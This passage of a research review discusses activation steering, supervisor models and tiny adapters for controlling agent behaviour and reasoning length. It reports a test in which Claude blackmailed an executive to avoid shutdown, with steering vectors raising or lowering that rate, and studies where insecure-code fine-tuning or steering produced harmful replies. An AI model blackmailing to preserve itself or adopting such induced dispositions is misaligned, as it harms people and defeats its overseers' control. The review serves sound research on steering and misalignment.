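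Without a supervisor, the agent, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 42.7 out of 100 on seven sets of questions, scored by how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. An untrained supervisor raised this to 44.5, and one trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 49.4 with fewer than one intervention per task. Intervening during the task helped more than training the same supervisor to plan in advance, which gave 45.9, or to check the final answer, which gave 44.9.

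The supervisor was a newer model, Qwen3 8B, so it may have done some of the agent's reasoning. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain grew to 17.1 points. Written supervision can also hurt performance. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the average from 42.5 to 35.3, while a trained one raised it to 47.8.

Neither study included activation steering, and the benchmarks differ too much to compare the gains with those from vectors. The important difference is that a supervisor can read that the actress has been found and tell the agent to look up her date of birth. With a fixed vector, another system would have to notice the change and choose a new vector, much as Zhao and colleagues' retrieval system did at the start of each task.

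### Whether any vector changed the goal

Laboratories have also steered agents in simulated safety tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which Claude worked as an email assistant. The model learned that it was about to be shut down and found compromising information about the executive responsible. It chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening a vector for despair raised this rate, and strengthening one for calm lowered it.

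The agent behaved very differently, but its goal may not have changed. The scenario already gave it a reason to resist the shutdown and a way to do so, so the vector may only have made the agent more willing to use a drastic method.

In a related experiment, Anthropic offered the model pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Adding an emotion vector while the model read one of the options changed how much it preferred that option. Steering can evidently affect which of two stated aims a model favours, but the experiment did not test whether the model would then pursue the activity over many steps.

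According to gentic.news, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the steering method from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, using the same kind of blackmail scenario. They questioned whether the control vectors were a valid baseline, because steering may have unpredictable side effects. If an unrelated vector also changes the rate of blackmail, a change under the intended vector is weaker evidence that that vector's meaning matters.

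Steering can change which tool an agent calls while the agent still tries to do what the user asked, as some of Wu and colleagues' examples show. When they steered a request to translate "hello" into French towards the calculator, Gemma 3 4B called the calculator with translate('hello', 'fr'). When they steered a weather request towards the search tool, the model searched for the weather in Tokyo. It is less clear whether the model kept the user's goal when they steered the translation request towards the music player, because it requested a song called "hello".

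None of these experiments shows a vector giving an agent a new goal that it then pursued as circumstances changed. Most changed how readily the agent acted, asked or stopped, and the successful multi-step tests left the goal in the prompt. The simulated stock market that Arike and colleagues used to measure goal drift would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could replace the sentence that tells the agent to cut emissions with a vector. If the vector supplied the goal, the agent would sell shares in polluting companies, buy shares in clean ones, and respond correctly when a company's emissions changed.

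## Small trained modules and long reasoning

A solution to a hard maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, with each step depending on earlier ones. Models usually learn to write such solutions through reinforcement learning, which can change billions of weights. Yet adding a constant vector at each layer, or an adapter with a few dozen trained parameters, can produce most of the improvement. This is the strongest evidence that a small change can control long, organised behaviour.

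### Training a vector by trial and error

A mean-difference vector needs examples with and without the behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added a vector to the output of every layer, starting from zero, and froze the model's own weights. The model attempted each problem 16 times and earned a reward r for each right answer. The advantage of an attempt y is

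a(y) = r(y) − average reward for that problem

If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then moves each vector v in the direction

average of a(y) × ∇ᵥ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the attempt and ∇ᵥ gives the change in v that raises it fastest. The right attempt becomes more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the vectors don't change, so this method can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves.

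The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. The model picked each token at random according to its probabilities, except in the second row, where it always took the most likely token.

| Model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most likely token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

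Measured from the first row, the vectors recovered about 97% of full training's gain in Qwen and 96% in Llama. But always taking the most likely token, with no training, recovers 36% of the gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama, so the vectors may have partly learned to make the model less random. Measured from the second row, the vectors recovered 95% of the gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama.

### From one layer to the next

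A vector at a single layer often produced much of the gain. In Qwen, layer 16 alone reached 40.1, and the last layer alone reached 29.4. A vector added at the last layer can only change the scores of particular words, because no later layer can process it. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers put "To" at the end of the prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. An opening word can evidently start a long solution, much as "Sorry" was enough to start a refusal in Zhu and Zhu's experiment.

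The vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and the markers that open Python comments. Most of its effect passed through the last layer's feed-forward network, and almost none came from changes in where the model attended.

Vectors at earlier layers are harder to interpret. The researchers compared the change a vector caused at each token with its average change over all tokens. One layer later, the changes in Qwen were still nearly uniform, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarities fell in later layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the end of the network. This is some evidence that later layers combine a constant vector with the context, in which case the rank-one limit on task vectors might not apply to it.

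An early vector did not turn into the vector trained for a later layer; the two were almost perpendicular. At the end of the network, however, vectors from all layers except the last had similar average effects, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Vectors at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model still contain about 100,000 numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far fewer. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

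W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many weight matrices can share.

Training just 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Across six test sets, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2.

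Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. That is more than the 20 bits needed to pick out one of the million ten-move plans counted earlier, but far fewer than the 4,092 needed for the arbitrary policy. It is also far too little to store solutions to the 7,500 training problems, so the adapter must have made some general change that helps with many problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

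The training method mattered a great deal. When the model learned by imitating written solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, it reached only 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation makes a model store irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward indicates only what helped. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best score, as expected if they already contain more knowledge.

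Llama models improved less than Qwen, and barely at all with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen's earlier training data may have included similar problems, in which case the adapter may partly have helped it recall them. All these results come from mathematics.

### Constant vectors against adapters

An ordinary low-rank adapter can add different amounts to different tokens, which usually gives it a small advantage over a constant vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) compared constant vectors with rank-4 adapters on four models, training each on GSM8K or the harder MATH set and testing it on both. The adapters scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 2.2 points across all 16. The vectors still beat full training in five comparisons.

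Some of the gains in that study may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.63% on GSM8K before training and 73.84% with vectors, but the scoring counted only boxed answers. A model that solved the problems without boxing its answers would have scored zero.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found clearer limits by training vectors, adapters and full models to imitate a teacher model. When the teacher was a version of the same model improved by reinforcement learning, one constant vector per layer recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks, including mathematics, science and programming. When the teacher behaved less like the student, vectors did worse than adapters, and adapters did worse than full training. Cai and colleagues suggest that imitating a less similar teacher requires changes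 that depend more on the input.

Constant vectors also did badly near the output, while adapters worked at every depth tested. To find out why, the researchers let the strength of the vector vary:

h' = h + b·σ(a·h)

Here b is the direction, and the function σ turns the weighted sum a·h into a strength for each token. This intervention improved the results at all four late layers tested. A version with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. Near the output, few layers remain to make a vector's effect depend on the context, so the intervention itself has to vary with the context.

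Where an adapter is placed also matters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that, in one reinforcement learning test, small adapters placed after each block of the network beat ordinary low-rank adapters by up to 3.2%, with 13 times fewer trained parameters.

How researchers find a constant vector can affect its performance more than the fact that it is constant. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares two kinds of vector for reproducing the effects of reinforcement learning on six image generators. Mean-difference vectors, which average the changes in activations, recovered 12% to 79% of the gain, while vectors fitted to the trained model's output recovered 90% to 96%. For drawing requested words correctly, the figures were 21.5% and 94.4%. Failures of mean-difference vectors, including those on reading orders and combined traits, are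 therefore weak evidence against constant vectors in general.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

Reasoning models often continue after they have found the answer. In runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B where confidence in the answer settled, it settled after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the reasoning ran to about 3,700. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) computes a mean-difference vector from activations before and after confidence settles.

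Adding the vector at layer 18 gave strong control over length, with a correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and the number of tokens. But it also cut off useful reasoning. At a strength that shortened the reasoning by 31%, accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. The vector pushes the model to stop at every token, whether or not the model has reached an answer.

The researchers then trained a low-rank adapter to apply the push at the right time. For each of 24 problems, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer, to find the earliest point at which it was already right. The adapter had to make the activations at layer 18 match

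h* = h + s(t)·c·u

where h is the original activation, u is the halt vector, c is the size of the push, and s(t) reaches its full value at the point they had found. An earlier version trained the adapter only to increase the activation's component along u. This disturbed the rest of the activation, and the most extreme adapter made the reasoning 43% longer.

The full target worked much better. On five test sets, the adapter shortened the reasoning by 20% to 24%, while accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. It cut more from problems where more of the reasoning was unnecessary (correlation 0.70). On the training problems, training with the halt vector made the reasoning 25% shorter, while the same training with a random direction made it 10% longer. The researchers needed the correct answers to train the adapter, but afterwards the model ran without those answers or any added vector.

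The vector thus pushed the model to stop, and the adapter learned when to apply that push. The result was fragile. Training on 150 problems instead of 24 almost eliminated the effect, although averaging several adapters trained on 24 problems each preserved it. Jayabahu and Adeleke tested only one model, and only on mathematics.

In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a length vector to steer models towards shorter solutions, then fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. Qwen2.5 7B's solutions became 22% shorter, while its average accuracy rose from 54.3% to 55.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, solutions became 16% shorter and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.3%. Steering too strongly made the models repeat themselves. One rival method based on reinforcement learning shortened the DeepSeek model's solutions by 56%, with an accuracy of 80.9%. In both studies the vector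 controlled how much the model reasoned, and neither tried to control which steps it took.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly elsewhere. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers later produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

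In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether constant vectors could do the same. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences in their activations to get the vectors. They added these to the original model's activations at strength 3. In the main experiment, they steered four of Qwen3.5 27B's 64 layers while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

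| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The researchers conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. However, a steering strength of 3 is three times the average change that fine-tuning made. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, strength 1 produced harmful replies only 0.32% of the time. The rate peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5, where almost all the text was incoherent.

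The test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment. Its prompts directly request harmful help, so a vector could succeed by weakening refusal. Earlier work, which Cao and colleagues cite, distinguishes weakened refusal from emergent misalignment, because a misaligned model can still refuse harmful requests while giving hostile answers to innocent questions. But vectors made from secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the result depends on what the model learned in fine-tuning.

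The vectors seem to have kept the disposition but lost much of the subject matter. Harmful replies from Qwen3.5 27B scored 40.3 out of 100 for unnecessary material about code after fine-tuning and 11.4 under steering. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering shifts dispositions more easily than it supplies content. Lu and colleagues' cap held a disposition steady along one direction, and these vectors show that a similarly small change can also disturb a disposition.

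### Selecting a skill or teaching one

Morris and colleagues, like Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, attribute their results to selection, meaning that the model can already reason and the small module makes it do so more often. If they are right, the module should fail when a task needs a skill the model lacks. The same module should also help with problems that need different plans, because the model itself works out the plan.

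Reasoning models write longer answers than ordinary ones, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that they also backtrack and express uncertainty more often. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* provides the best test of the first prediction. The researchers trained 5 to 15 vectors for such behaviours in each base model. When the base model and its reasoning version predicted different next tokens, a classifier built from the reasoning model chose which vector to add.

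This recovered about 76% of the gain for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but about 11% for five whose training included imitating worked solutions. Selection predicts this difference, because reinforcement learning builds on a model's own successful attempts, while imitation can introduce methods it never used. Cai and colleagues' results with more distant teachers also support this explanation. However, the researchers who tested the nine models acknowledge that the vectors for the imitation-trained ones may simply have been harder to find.

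None of these experiments showed that the original model lacked the skill. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, vectors recovered 97.7% of an adapter's gain from reinforcement learning on image prompts that the base model had failed three times out of three. But the base model succeeded on 14.9% of those prompts at a fourth attempt, so it could sometimes do them. A cleaner test would use an invented operation that the model never gets right, however often it tries. Reinforcement learning would then have no successes to reward, so the vector, the adapter and the full model would all have to learn from worked examples.

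Evidence for the second prediction is better, at least within mathematics. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that vectors trained on GSM8K averaged 45.5% on the harder MATH problems, compared with 47.4% for vectors trained on MATH and 15.9% for the untrained models. Each vector stays constant across problems that need many different solutions.

The direction may also carry little information about the solution. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in sequence on science questions, with each set perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. However, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained two perpendicular vectors for mathematics, each at a single layer, and neither matched the original.

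The order of the steps still matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, choosing vectors at random instead of with the classifier reduced recovery in two models from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The classifier could track the solution because it used the activations of a reasoning model that had processed the text so far. With a constant vector, the frozen model has to choose each step itself, based on the problem and its own earlier steps.

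These studies rewarded right answers or copied a model trained to give them. None tried to use two vectors to make a model solve the same problem by two different methods. Cai and colleagues also note that they did not test agents acting over several turns, where the result of one action can make the next planned step useless.
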